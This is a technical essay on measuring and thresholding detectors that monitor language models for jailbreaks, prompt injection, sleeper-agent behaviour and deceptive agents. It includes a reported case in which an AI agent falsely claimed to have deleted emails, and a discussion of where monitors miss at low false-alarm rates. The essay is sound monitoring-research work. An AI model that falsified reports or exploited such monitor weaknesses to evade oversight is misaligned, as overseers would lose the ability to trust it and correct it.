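In the ten-prompt example, exchanging the negative at 6.1 with the positive at 5.2 corrects one pair and raises the AUC from 0.88 to 0.92. Exchanging the negative at 4.4 with the positive at 3.0 instead has the same effect on the AUC. The precision–recall area rises from 0.903 to 0.943 after the first exchange but only to 0.927 after the second. This test set is balanced, so, as McDermott and colleagues argue, the extra weight on the top of the ranking can't come from imbalance. But imbalance does increase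 that weight. With ten copies of each negative, the first exchange raises the area from 0.70 to 0.84 and the second only to 0.72. The popular rule is therefore partly justified, though not for the reason usually given.

The choice between the areas should depend on which mistakes do more harm. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision–recall area when false positives are much worse than false negatives, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising molecules. They recommend the AUC when missed positives are the main concern, or when a researcher is comparing detectors without a particular use in mind.

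Selecting a detector by precision–recall area can also favor populations with higher base rates. One simulation used two groups, with 5% and 1% positive cases. It repeatedly tried random changes to the ranking and kept the one that most improved the precision–recall area. The AUC rose in the group with 5% positives and fell in the group with 1%. When changes were selected by AUC instead, it rose in both groups. A company that uses precision–recall area to select one monitor for several products might similarly end up with a detector tuned to the product that attracts the most attacks.

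A search of more than 1.5 million papers, together with a manual search, found 424 that state the rule, 167 of which cite no source for it. The others most often cite Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve but never claimed that the area under it was a better summary than the AUC.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tested whether the precision–recall area can be corrected for the base rate. They simulated detectors on 10,000 cases with positives and negatives in ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. The AUC stayed constant on average, but the precision–recall area changed drastically. Subtracting the chance level, dividing by it or rescaling between chance and 1 didn't fix this, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of the detector's curve. They instead distinguish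 detectors that differ at the top of the ranking by measuring the ROC area only up to an FPR of 10%, which doesn't depend on the class ratio.

That result is relevant to *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), which uses language models' activations to find the tokens where a hallucination begins. Only 2.4% of tokens are positives. One baseline had an AUC of 0.900 but a precision–recall area of 0.330. The study's own detector had a precision–recall area of 0.362, which the paper describes as a 15-fold improvement over chance. The largest possible improvement over chance on a balanced set is twofold, so the 15-fold figure depends as much on the base rate as on the detector.

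Researchers still disagree in 2026 about which measure to use when positives and negatives are imbalanced. *External Observers May See More Clearly* uses the precision–recall area as its primary measure because of the imbalance, while *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses the AUC because it is robust to imbalance. The AUC suits the second study because it compares detectors across languages, and the share of wrong answers can differ between languages. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing measures, still teaches that the AUC can be misleading when positives are rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early esophageal cancer, cites McDermott and colleagues for the view that neither the AUC nor the precision–recall area is always preferable, and adds that neither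 shows how much work false positives create.

One attempted compromise is the area under a precision–recall–gain curve, which *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for predicting where species live, reports. Flach and Kull's curve rescales precision and recall so that chance is zero at every base rate. The choice between areas matters little to someone running a monitor, though, because the ROC curve and a base rate together determine precision at every threshold, and precision at the threshold in use is more informative than either area.

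### Dividing a fixed number of prompts

The class ratio doesn't change the expected AUC, but it does change how precisely a test measures it. For a detector with no signal and no ties, the standard error is

SE = √[(n_P + n_N + 1) / (12 × n_P × n_N)]

The table applies this to 200 prompts. It also gives the earlier bounds, each at 95% confidence, for a fixed threshold that makes no mistakes.

| Positives + negatives | Standard error of the AUC | TPR could be as low as | FPR could be as high as |
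|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 100 | 0.041 | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| 50 + 150 | 0.047 | 94.2% | 2.0% |
| 20 + 180 | 0.068 | 86.1% | 1.7% |
| 10 + 190 | 0.094 | 74.1% | 1.6% |

A test with 10 positives and 190 negatives measures the AUC about as precisely as one with 19 of each, which uses only about a fifth as many prompts. An equal split is best for a detector with no signal and usually close to best for a good one. By DeLong's formula, the group with more variable placements should get more prompts, but the gain is often small. If the placements have standard deviations of 0.2 in one group and 0.1 in the other, the ideal split of 200 prompts is two to one, which lowers the standard error from 0.022 with an equal split to 0.021.

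Supporting a claim that the FPR is below 1% takes 299 negatives with no false alarms, so 200 prompts are too few however they are split between positives and negatives. Similarly, Bajwa and Poesio mark the TPR at an FPR of 1% as not available in their tables when a test set has fewer than 100 negatives, because a single false alarm would put the FPR above 1%.

Negatives are usually easy to obtain, so adding more is often the practical solution. Adding 900 negatives to a set of 100 positives and 100 negatives lowers the standard error from 0.041 to 0.030 and the upper bound on the FPR from 3.0% to 0.3%. Another 9,000 would lower the bound to 0.03%, but the standard error only to 0.029.

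Some researchers discard negatives until the two groups are equal in size. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of probes for invented references, does this so that a probe can't get high accuracy by always predicting the larger class. This is a good reason when the measure is accuracy, but it doesn't apply to the AUC, which the study also uses. Discarding negatives at random leaves the expected AUC unchanged and makes the estimate less precise. A researcher who wants a balanced measure at one threshold can keep all the data and use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR.

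Discarding positives to imitate a low base rate is even worse. An earlier version of the study of hijacked agents did this, and one detector's confidence interval at a 2% attack rate was 2.46 times as wide as when the researchers kept all the runs and weighted them. Weighting makes each attacked run count for less, so that attacks make up 2% of the total weight. At a fixed threshold, this gives the same precision as the formula above.

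### Easy and hard negatives

Copying every negative equally leaves the AUC unchanged, but copying only the easy ones raises it. The AUC against a mixture of negatives is the average of the AUCs against each kind, weighted by their shares. Suppose 90% of the negatives are easy, with an AUC of 1.00, and 10% are hard, with an AUC of 0.60. Then

AUC = 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.96

A researcher can get almost any AUC between 0.60 and 1.00 from this detector by changing the mix of easy and hard negatives. The AUC is 0.80 when half the negatives are hard and 0.996 when 1% are.

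Detectors with the same AUC can also behave very differently. Suppose the scores of the positives and hard negatives follow normal distributions with equal spread. If the operator allows an FPR of 1%, the detector can flag 10% of the hard negatives, and it then catches about 18% of the positives. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.96 against a single kind of negative would catch about 56%.

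In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, three detectors flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary harmless runs. The paper concludes that the mix of negatives affects precision as much as the base rate does, and that a precision figure is therefore nearly meaningless without a description of the negatives.

A ROC curve carries over to a new base rate only if the mix of cases within each class stays the same, as Webb and Ting (2005) point out in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, reply that this concern applies mainly to one of two general types of problem, and that realistic problems of the other type exist. Misuse of a language model could easily be of the first type. If a new jailbreak spreads online, the base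 rate rises because one particular kind of positive becomes common. If the detector misses that kind, its TPR falls as the base rate rises, and an operator who updates only the base rate in the formula will overestimate the detector's performance.

### Balance within each source

A test set can have equal numbers of positives and negatives and still reward a shortcut. Suppose a researcher collects prompts from two websites:

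| | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| First website | 90 | 10 |
| Second website | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Suppose a dataset draws its prompts from two websites, and the first supplies 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. A detector that only identifies the website scores every prompt from the first as 1 and every prompt from the second as 0. Its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 10%, so its AUC is (1 + 0.9 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.90. Within either website, the AUC is 0.50 because all the scores are tied.

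*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a study of whether activations and other signals can predict which attempts at a problem succeed, gives a general formula for pooled groups:

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUC between groups

Here λ is the share of positive–negative pairs that come from the same group. In the website example, 1,800 of the 10,000 pairs do, so λ is 0.18. If the website still determines the ranking between websites, but the detector now also ranks the prompts within each website perfectly, the pooled AUC rises only from 0.90 to 0.99. The detector that scored 0.90 had learned nothing about the property itself, though a reader might take that score to mean it had learned most of what it could.

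*FREA* (2026), a benchmark for judging whether chemical reactions are feasible, shows that real collections can be this lopsided. Between 11.4% and 84.9% of the reactions are feasible, depending on the source. Scoring each reaction by its source's share of feasible reactions, without looking at the reaction itself, gives an AUC of 0.821 when the sources are pooled. One model also has a higher pooled AUC than another (0.825 against 0.819) but a lower average AUC within sources (0.697 against 0.726). The benchmark's main results therefore use the average within sources.

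Someone who looks only at the content can miss the shortcut. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a public collection of brain scans in which the scans without tumours come from a different source from those with tumours. A classifier given only properties of the image files, and no anatomy, distinguished the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. For prompts, the equivalent might be a trailing space or a particular kind of quotation mark.

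Equal class counts don't prevent this. *ReuScope* (2026), a study of images from swallowable cameras, compared training sets that had equal class counts but took different classes mainly from different sources. Two models trained on such sets had balanced accuracies of about 0.39 on images from outside the largest source, compared with 0.745 for a model trained on the full data. This is consistent with a shortcut, according to the study, though having fewer training images may explain part of the loss.

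The remedy is to keep the same ratio of positives to negatives in every source, though it needn't be one to one. If each website supplies 20 positives and 80 negatives, a detector that recognises only the website has equal TPR and FPR, so its AUC is 0.50. When a source has only positives or only negatives, as with 11 of Fomin's 18 datasets, the AUC within that source can't be computed, and the researcher has to find examples of the missing kind or leave the source out of the pooled figure.

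### Choosing the mix and reporting it

A test set doesn't need the same proportion of positives as real traffic. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a test set that matched the traffic would need a million prompts to include 100 positives, and nearly all of those prompts would be easy negatives. It makes more sense to collect enough positives and negatives separately and apply the real proportions afterwards.

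Suppose a detector catches 90% of positives and flags 0.2% of ordinary negatives and 20% of hard negatives, and the base rate is 1 in 1,000. Its precision depends on the assumed mix of negatives:

| Hard negatives among all negatives | Overall FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2% | 31% |
| 3% | 0.8% | 10% |
| half | 10.1% | 0.9% |

If 3% of real negatives are hard, a test without hard negatives would put the reviewers' workload at about a third of its true size, and a test with equal numbers of hard and easy negatives would put it at more than ten times its true size. Someone who measured the false positive rate separately for each kind can calculate whichever row applies and update the result when the traffic changes.

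The operator may not know the base rate either. Solving for it from the share of traffic that the detector flags looks tempting:

π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 95%, an FPR of 1% and 1.094% of traffic flagged, this gives the correct base rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the test measured the FPR as 1.1% instead, the estimate falls slightly below zero. Having people label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged prompts is more reliable. Without those labels, a range of base rates reflects the uncertainty better than a single guess.

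A useful report gives the number of positives and negatives from each source, and the AUC and FPR for each kind of negative. It also gives the TPR and FPR at the threshold in use, with their intervals, and the precision at that threshold for two or three plausible base rates. If it includes a precision–recall area, it should also state the test set's base rate and how the program joined the points on the curve. An operator whose traffic has a different mix of prompts can then recalculate the precision without rerunning the test, as long as the prompts of each kind resemble those in the test set.

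## Reading the low-false-alarm end of the curve

A monitor that screens heavy traffic can use only a narrow strip at the left edge of its ROC curve. Suppose a model answers a million prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless, and reviewers can read 1,000 flagged prompts a day. The FPR has to stay below about 0.1%. Redwood Research, which studies monitors for AI agents, considers an even stricter limit of about one audit for every 10,000 actions. Neither limit allows a threshold with an FPR of 20%, so the TPR at that point is irrelevant.

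The part of the curve with FPRs from 0 to 1% hardly affects the AUC. The area under it is its width times its average height, and the height can't exceed 1, so it contributes at most 0.01. A detector that caught nothing until its FPR reached 1%, and everything after that, would have an AUC of 0.99.

Above 0.99, the AUC does guarantee something at an FPR of 1%. If the TPR is t at an FPR of f, the curve can't be higher than t to the left of f or higher than 1 to the right of it, so the AUC is at most 1 − f(1 − t). Rearranging gives

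TPR at FPR f ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC) / f

An AUC of 0.995 therefore guarantees a TPR of at least 50% at an FPR of 1%, and an AUC of 0.999 guarantees 90%. At an FPR of 0.1%, even 0.999 guarantees nothing. (These guarantees apply to the curve from the test, not to new prompts.)

### Two curves with the same area

Detector C's curve rises vertically from (0, 0) to (0, 0.8), then runs straight to (1, 1). Detector D's curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.2, 1), then stays flat. Both have an AUC of 0.90. The curves cross at an FPR of about 17%.

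| FPR | TPR of detector C | TPR of detector D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

On a day with a million harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, each detector raises 10,000 false alarms at an FPR of 1%, but C catches 80 of the harmful prompts and D catches 5. D would be the better choice for an operator who can send a fifth of all traffic to a lightweight second checker, because at that rate D misses no harmful prompts and C misses 16.

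Real probes with similar AUCs can also differ widely at a low FPR. Bajwa and Poesio tested probes for high-stakes conversations on 500 positives and 500 negatives. Two of them had AUCs of 0.962 and 0.968, but at an FPR of 1% they caught 39.8% and 68.4% of the positives. On a set of real conversations, the probe with the higher AUC (0.774 against 0.755) caught fewer positives at an FPR of 1% (5.1% against 7.3%), so the two curves must cross. However, the confidence intervals of those two AUCs overlap, and neither probe would be much use at that FPR.

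### A practice from privacy research

The simplest remedy is to report the TPR at a fixed FPR. The researcher sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of the negatives score above it, then reports the share of positives that also score above it.

Privacy researchers focused on low false-alarm rates before people who monitor language models did. A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected to judging such attacks by accuracy or AUC. They compare a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first exposes anybody.

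The same problem appeared in a real attack, which classifies an image as training data if the model's error on it is small. The attack was right about 60% of the time on a balanced set. But among the 1% of images with the smallest errors, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Its TPR was zero at an FPR of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. It was good at recognising images that had not been in the training data, which is of little use to an attacker.

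Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes and, for quick comparisons, giving the TPR at an FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They prefer this to precision and recall because it doesn't depend on the base rate, which an attacker often doesn't know. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten the same width. FPRs below 1% take up 1 mm of an ordinary 10 cm axis, but 6 cm of a logarithmic axis of the same length that runs from 0.001% to 100%.

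By 2026, reporting performance at low false-alarm rates had become standard in privacy research. *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a new attack, calls this the convention and gives the AUC only as a supplement.

Alex Rozenshteyn, whose background is in privacy research, proposed on the forum LessWrong that people who build detectors of misaligned models do the same. The proposal asks for the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and for a ROC curve with both axes logarithmic. It was a response to Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes, which had AUCs above 0.99. Anthropic had enlarged the part of its plots below an FPR of 5%, from which a reader could estimate the TPR at 1% but not at 0.1%. Monte M, one of the researchers behind the probes, liked the suggestion and replied with a new plot and these figures:

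| FPR | TPR |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.6% |
| 1% | 89.5% |
| 5% | 96.8% |

The probe catches about nine in ten dangerous prompts at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, but only a quarter of them at an FPR of 0.1%. If the scores in both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.99 would give a true positive rate of about 58% at an FPR of 0.1%, so a reader couldn't have predicted the probe's weakness there from the AUC.

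Logarithmic axes can't show an FPR of zero. They also stretch the part of the curve based on the fewest negatives, so a jump that fills a third of the plot may come from one or two prompts. Redwood Research uses a related scale, plotting each rate p as log(p / (1 − p)), and finds that the low-FPR part of the curve tends to be a straight line. Its monitors are prompted language models, not probes. If the same holds for probes, a researcher could extend the line to estimate the TPR at FPRs too low to measure, though the line may not stay straight there.

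### Deceptive agents at three false positive rates

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, shows how much can depend on a single percentage point. Agents did everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as email and shopping, under pressure from broken files, usage limits or orders from an authority. A language model then compared each agent's reports to the user with the record of what the agent had done, and labelled a report as falsification if it made an explicit claim that the record contradicted. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted every email that qualified.

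The researchers replayed the agents' transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. They scored each transcript by the highest probe score on any token the agent wrote. The table gives the results on transcripts from Gemini. The combined detector raises an alarm if any of its three probes (for falsification, concealment and evasive wording) does.

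| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Combined | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

If both classes had normally distributed scores with equal spread, an AUC of 0.979 would mean a TPR of about 71% at an FPR of 1%, 79% at 2% and 89% at 5%. The falsification probe's TPR is much lower than this at an FPR of 1% and higher at 5%, because most of the falsified trajectories have scores in the narrow range between the thresholds for those two FPRs. The probe caught seven of the 37 falsified trajectories at an FPR of 1% and 21 at 2%. With so few trajectories, the 95% intervals for the TPR are wide, roughly 10–34% and 41–71%.

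The TPR counts whole trajectories, but the FPR counts single neutral turns, so an FPR of 1% may be less strict than it sounds. (Redwood Research also mixes units, using trajectories for the TPR and actions for the FPR.) The benchmark's trajectories average 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently across turns, about 15% of neutral trajectories of that length would contain at least one. The real share was probably much lower. If the AUC of 0.979 compares whole trajectories, then by the inequality given earlier, the detector flagged at most 2.6% of the 295 negative trajectories at the threshold that flags 1% of turns. The false alarms must then have been concentrated in a few trajectories, unless the neutral turns came from other trajectories. An operator would want both rates, because a reviewer who has to open the whole transcript after each alarm needs the rate per trajectory.

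Jumps like these also make a single TPR an unreliable summary of a detector's performance. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a jailbreak detector caught 11.4% of one family of attacks at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Raising the FPR limit from 5% to 8% would change a team's judgment of the detector on this family from useless to perfect.

Whether activations seem to help can also depend on the false-alarm budget. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compares a monitor that uses both activations and outwardly observable signals with one that uses only the observable signals. The combined monitor had an AUC of 0.957 on one dataset. At a threshold certified for an FPR of 5%, its TPR was 64%, which was 26 percentage points higher than without activations (95% interval 15 to 43). At 10%, its TPR was 74%, but the gain was only 8 points (interval −2 to 22). The researchers had required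 in advance a TPR of at least 80% at both budgets, so the monitor failed despite its AUC. Reporting the TPR at several FPRs makes such differences visible. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports it at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, because blocking too many harmless prompts can make a safeguard unusable.

### The smallest rate a test can measure

A test with n negatives measures the FPR in steps of 1/n, so with 50 negatives the smallest FPR above zero is 2%. The curve is flat between 0 and 2%, so a program that looks up the TPR at an FPR of 1% will return the TPR with no false alarms. That value depends on a single prompt, the highest-scoring negative. If that prompt scores higher than 20 of 50 positives, the reported TPR is 60%. The TPR might have been 90% if the test had happened not to include that prompt.

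| Negatives | Smallest FPR above zero | False alarms at an FPR of 1% | False alarms at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | not measurable | not measurable |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | not measurable |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 10 |

These are the minimum numbers of benign examples needed to observe a given false-alarm rate, and certifying that rate takes about three times as many. Redwood Research's 2,000 benign trajectories contain about 82,000 actions, so its budget of one false alarm per 10,000 actions allows about eight.

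Bajwa and Poesio report the TPR at an FPR of 1% only for test sets with at least 100 negatives. This excludes the two sets on which their deception probes did best, the held-out statements and AI Liar, which has only 27 negatives. Roleplaying has 371, enough to report a figure. On Roleplaying, the three probes that had an AUC of 1.000 on the held-out statements caught between 1.6% and 7.8% of deceptive answers at an FPR of 1%, when random flagging would have caught 1%. Omitting the figure for the other two sets is more honest than reporting one, but it means that the tests with the highest AUCs provide no evidence about performance at the FPRs at which a monitor would run.

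Counting turns instead of trajectories gives finer steps in the false-alarm rate. The 295 negative trajectories in *AgentDecept*, at about 16 turns each, would supply several thousand turns. But turns from the same trajectory are correlated, so there are fewer independent samples than turns.

### The partial area

A partial area measures the strip under the curve between two FPRs, usually from 0 up to a limit t:

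partial area = ∫₀ᵗ TPR(f) df

*Logistic push* (2016), a paper on training classifiers to maximise the partial area under the curve, describes this area as a measure of sensitivity over the FPRs that a clinic would accept. For an FPR limit of t = 1%, the partial area is 0.00801 for detector C and 0.00025 for detector D. Dividing by t gives average TPRs of 80% and 2.5%.

Another way to normalise comes from McClish. A perfect detector has a partial area of t and a detector with random scores has t²/2, so the formula

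½ × [1 + (partial area − t²/2) / (t − t²/2)]

gives 1 for the perfect detector and 0.5 for the random one, as with a full AUC. Detector C gets 0.90 and detector D gets 0.51. Since C's result is 0.80 under one method and 0.90 under the other, a partial area means little unless the report names the method and the limit. *omicsNPC*, which tests methods for finding relevant genes, uses McClish's version with a limit of 10%, because laboratories can afford to follow up only the few genes at the top of a list.

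*LeakBoost* recommends the partial area because it averages over many thresholds, which makes it less sensitive than a single TPR to the score of any one negative. But with 500 negatives and a false-positive limit of 1%, it still depends on only the five highest-scoring negatives. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas may lack the statistical power to detect a difference, and that the result can depend strongly on the chosen range. If two curves cross, a researcher who chooses the range after seeing them can often determine which detector has the larger partial area.

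Using a partial area doesn't always reduce statistical power. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a comparison between a computer program and radiologists at telling malignant from benign tumours on mammograms. The full AUCs did not differ significantly (p = 0.21), but the areas above a TPR of 90% did (p = 0.03). The researchers chose that region because missing a cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy. An operator who mainly fears missed attacks could likewise care more about the top of the curve than its left edge.

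### Why the AUC is still useful

The AUC varies less from sample to sample than the TPR at a low FPR because the AUC uses every negative. Suppose scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the true AUC is 0.95, and the test has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. The true TPR at an FPR of 1% is then 50%. The standard error is about 0.004 for the AUC and about 0.05 for the TPR, 11 times as large. Part of this difference reflects scale, since a small improvement in this detector raises the TPR five to six times as much as the AUC. After allowing for that, the TPR is about half as precise, so detecting the same improvement with the TPR takes roughly four times as many prompts.

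This makes the AUC a sensible measure for choosing a layer or a pooling method on a few hundred prompts, but only if the candidates' curves have similar shapes. The AUC gives no basis for choosing between detectors C and D.

The AUC also doesn't require anyone to agree on an acceptable FPR, which helps a researcher who publishes a probe without knowing who will run it. Bajwa and Poesio make the AUC their main measure because their probes' scores are on different scales. That is a good argument against accuracy at a fixed threshold, but not against the TPR at a fixed FPR, because the researcher sets each detector's threshold from its own scores on the negatives.

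## Choosing a threshold and testing it

A ROC curve shows which pairs of TPR and FPR a detector can achieve. An operator has to choose one pair, then check that its threshold gives similar rates on prompts that were not used to choose it.

### Three rules for picking a point

The simplest rule is to choose the threshold with the largest difference between TPR and FPR, called Youden's index. For the hundred invented prompts in the first section, the difference is 58 percentage points at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 and 72 points at 0.5, so the rule gives 0.5. It requires no information about the traffic or the harm that errors do, but it gives equal weight to a point of TPR and a point of FPR. In a million prompts with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, one point of TPR is 10 positives and one point of FPR is 9,990 negatives. At that base rate, the rule suits only an operator who would accept 999 extra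 false alarms to catch one more positive.

An operator who can put a price on errors can minimise the expected cost instead. If a miss costs c_M, a false alarm costs c_F and the base rate is π, the average cost per prompt is

π × (1 − TPR) × c_M + (1 − π) × FPR × c_F

Lowering the threshold usually raises both the TPR and the FPR. It saves money as long as the gain in TPR, divided by the increase in FPR, is greater than

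(c_F / c_M) × (1 − π) / π

The slope of the ROC curve is the gain in TPR per unit of FPR. The best point is therefore where the slope drops to the odds that a prompt is negative, multiplied by the ratio of the harm of a false positive to the harm of a false negative.

The curve for the hundred prompts has a slope of 30 up to the threshold of 0.8, because flagging 60% of positives costs an FPR of only 2%. The slope is 2.4 between 0.8 and 0.5, 0.46 between 0.5 and 0.2, and 0.06 after that. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the rule gives these results:

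| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Required slope | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | flag nothing |
| 100 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the third row, the errors in a million prompts at a threshold of 0.5 are together as bad as about 200,000 false alarms, compared with 220,000 at 0.8 and 400,000 at 0.2.

This rule is hard to apply because few operators know, to within a factor of five, what a missed cyber attack costs or how common attacks are, and the table shows that an error of that size can change the answer. Kramár and colleagues put weights directly on the error rates, which assumes a base rate without stating it. They gave a weight of 50 to the FPR on ordinary requests and 5 to the share of attacks missed. (The FPR on hard negatives had a weight of 2, but the validation data that set the threshold contained no hard negatives.) Their threshold is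 therefore at the point where the ROC curve has a slope of 10. That slope implies that a missed attack is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 10,000 times as bad if it is 1 in 100,000.

A team with a fixed number of reviewers may prefer to choose the highest FPR its reviewers can handle and use the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares probes and other classifiers this way, with every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Setting a refusal rate requires no labels, because the researcher only has to rank the conversations by score and refuse the top 0.1%. This works well when the share of harmful conversations is much smaller than the refusal rate. If 20 of 10,000 conversations were harmful, even a perfect detector limited to ten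 refusals would miss half of them.

### Why the test set flatters a threshold

Each of these rules can choose a threshold that looks good partly by luck. Suppose a detector's scores are random, so that on new prompts its TPR equals its FPR on average at every threshold. On any test set, some threshold will still look better than chance, and Youden's rule will choose it. With 5 positives and 5 negatives, the largest difference between TPR and FPR averages 31 percentage points. With 50 of each it averages 12 points, and with 500 of each, 4. For a detector with real signal, this bias is usually smaller, but it still makes the detector look better than it is.

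Choosing a threshold to meet a false positive rate (FPR) budget on the test set also makes the measured FPR too low on average. Suppose a researcher has 100 test negatives and a budget of 5%, and sets the threshold at the sixth-highest score, so that exactly five negatives score above it. The measured FPR is 5% because the researcher chose the threshold to make it so. On new negatives from the same source, the FPR would average 5.9%, with a 62% chance that the threshold's true FPR exceeds the budget.

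### Locking a threshold on separate negatives

The remedy is to choose the threshold on a calibration set and measure the error rates on a test set. A stricter choice of rank can also keep the risk of exceeding the budget low. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses this procedure, which comes from older work in statistics:

1. Fix everything else about the detector, including its layer, its weights and its way of combining scores.
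2. Collect m negatives that resemble the traffic, are independent of each other, and played no part in training. Rank their scores, highest first.
3. For each rank r, compute an upper bound on the true FPR of a threshold set at the r-th highest score.
4. Take the largest r whose bound is within the budget, and flag only prompts that score strictly above that threshold.
5. If no rank qualifies, set no threshold.
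6. Run the detector once on the test set and report the TPR and FPR.

The bound in step 3 holds for any distribution of scores. For each calibration score, consider the share of all possible negatives that score higher. If there are no ties, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The r-th highest score has the r-th smallest share, which is the true FPR when that score is the threshold. The r-th smallest of m such shares follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, so the 95% bound is the 95th percentile of that distribution. Ties only make the bound more conservative, provided that the detector doesn't flag scores equal to the threshold.

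For 100 calibration negatives, the bounds are:

| Threshold set at | Calibration negatives above it | True FPR could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| highest score | 0 | 3.0% |
| 2nd highest | 1 | 4.7% |
| 3rd highest | 2 | 6.2% |
| 4th highest | 3 | 7.6% |
| 5th highest | 4 | 8.9% |
| 6th highest | 5 | 10.2% |

The threshold can be set at the second-highest score under a 5% budget and at the fifth-highest under a 10% budget. These bounds are the same as for a threshold fixed in advance that raised the same number of false alarms. They hold only if the researcher chooses the rank from m and the budget alone, rather than trying several ranks and keeping the one with the best TPR.

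The procedure therefore needs at least 59 negatives for a 5% budget and 29 for a 10% budget. With fewer, even a threshold at the highest calibration score might exceed the budget, so the procedure sets no threshold. The detector then raises no alarms, and its FPR of zero should not count as a success.

A cautious threshold lowers the TPR. With 100 calibration negatives, the threshold for a 5% FPR budget has an average true FPR of only 2.0%, so the detector misses positives that a threshold with an FPR closer to 5% would have caught. With 372 negatives, the procedure can use the twelfth-highest score as the threshold, and the average rises to 3.2%. More calibration negatives therefore allow a lower threshold and a higher TPR without changing the detector.

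The guarantee covers only the average FPR over traffic like the calibration set, so one product or language can have a much higher FPR than the rest. It fails if the negatives depend on each other or if the traffic changes.

### What counts as one alarm

An agent may take dozens of steps in one task, and a monitor that scores every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the FPR is 5% per step and false alarms are independent, the share of harmless ten-step tasks with at least one alarm is

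1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If a detector has a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% per step and its false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 steps is 64%. In practice, false alarms are rarely independent. Among ten-step tasks, the share with a false alarm would be 5% if the false alarms all fell in as few tasks as possible, and 50% if no task had more than one. The FPR per step therefore doesn't determine how many tasks a reviewer will have to open.

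The operator should first decide what counts against the budget, which might be a blocked request, a paused task or a transcript that someone has to read. If it is a paused task, the researcher gives each harmless calibration task the highest score of any of its steps and ranks the tasks by those scores. Steps within a task can then depend on each other without affecting the bound. This makes the sample smaller, since 100 tasks of ten steps each provide 100 calibration negatives instead of 1,000.

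### An audit of four monitoring tasks

Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud wrote *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* to find out whether monitors with a high AUC would still be useful with thresholds locked in this way. The audit covers four tasks:

- Recognising high-stakes inputs, from the dataset that McKenzie and colleagues used.
- Predicting whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, before it has written anything.
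- Predicting whether an agent that has just read a prompt injection will carry out the attacker's goal. The cases come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, and each case has ten attempts.
- Predicting whether a browser agent will fail its task in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records.

For the first two tasks, the table shows the joint monitor, which combines activations with features of the visible text. The other rows show monitors that use only activations. FPR and TPR are the false positive and true positive rates on the test set.

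| Task | Calibration negatives | AUC | 5% budget: FPR, TPR | 10% budget: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| AgentDojo, mean over tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
| Browser agent | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

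No monitor met Gao's requirement of a TPR of at least 80% at both budgets, for reasons that differ from task to task.

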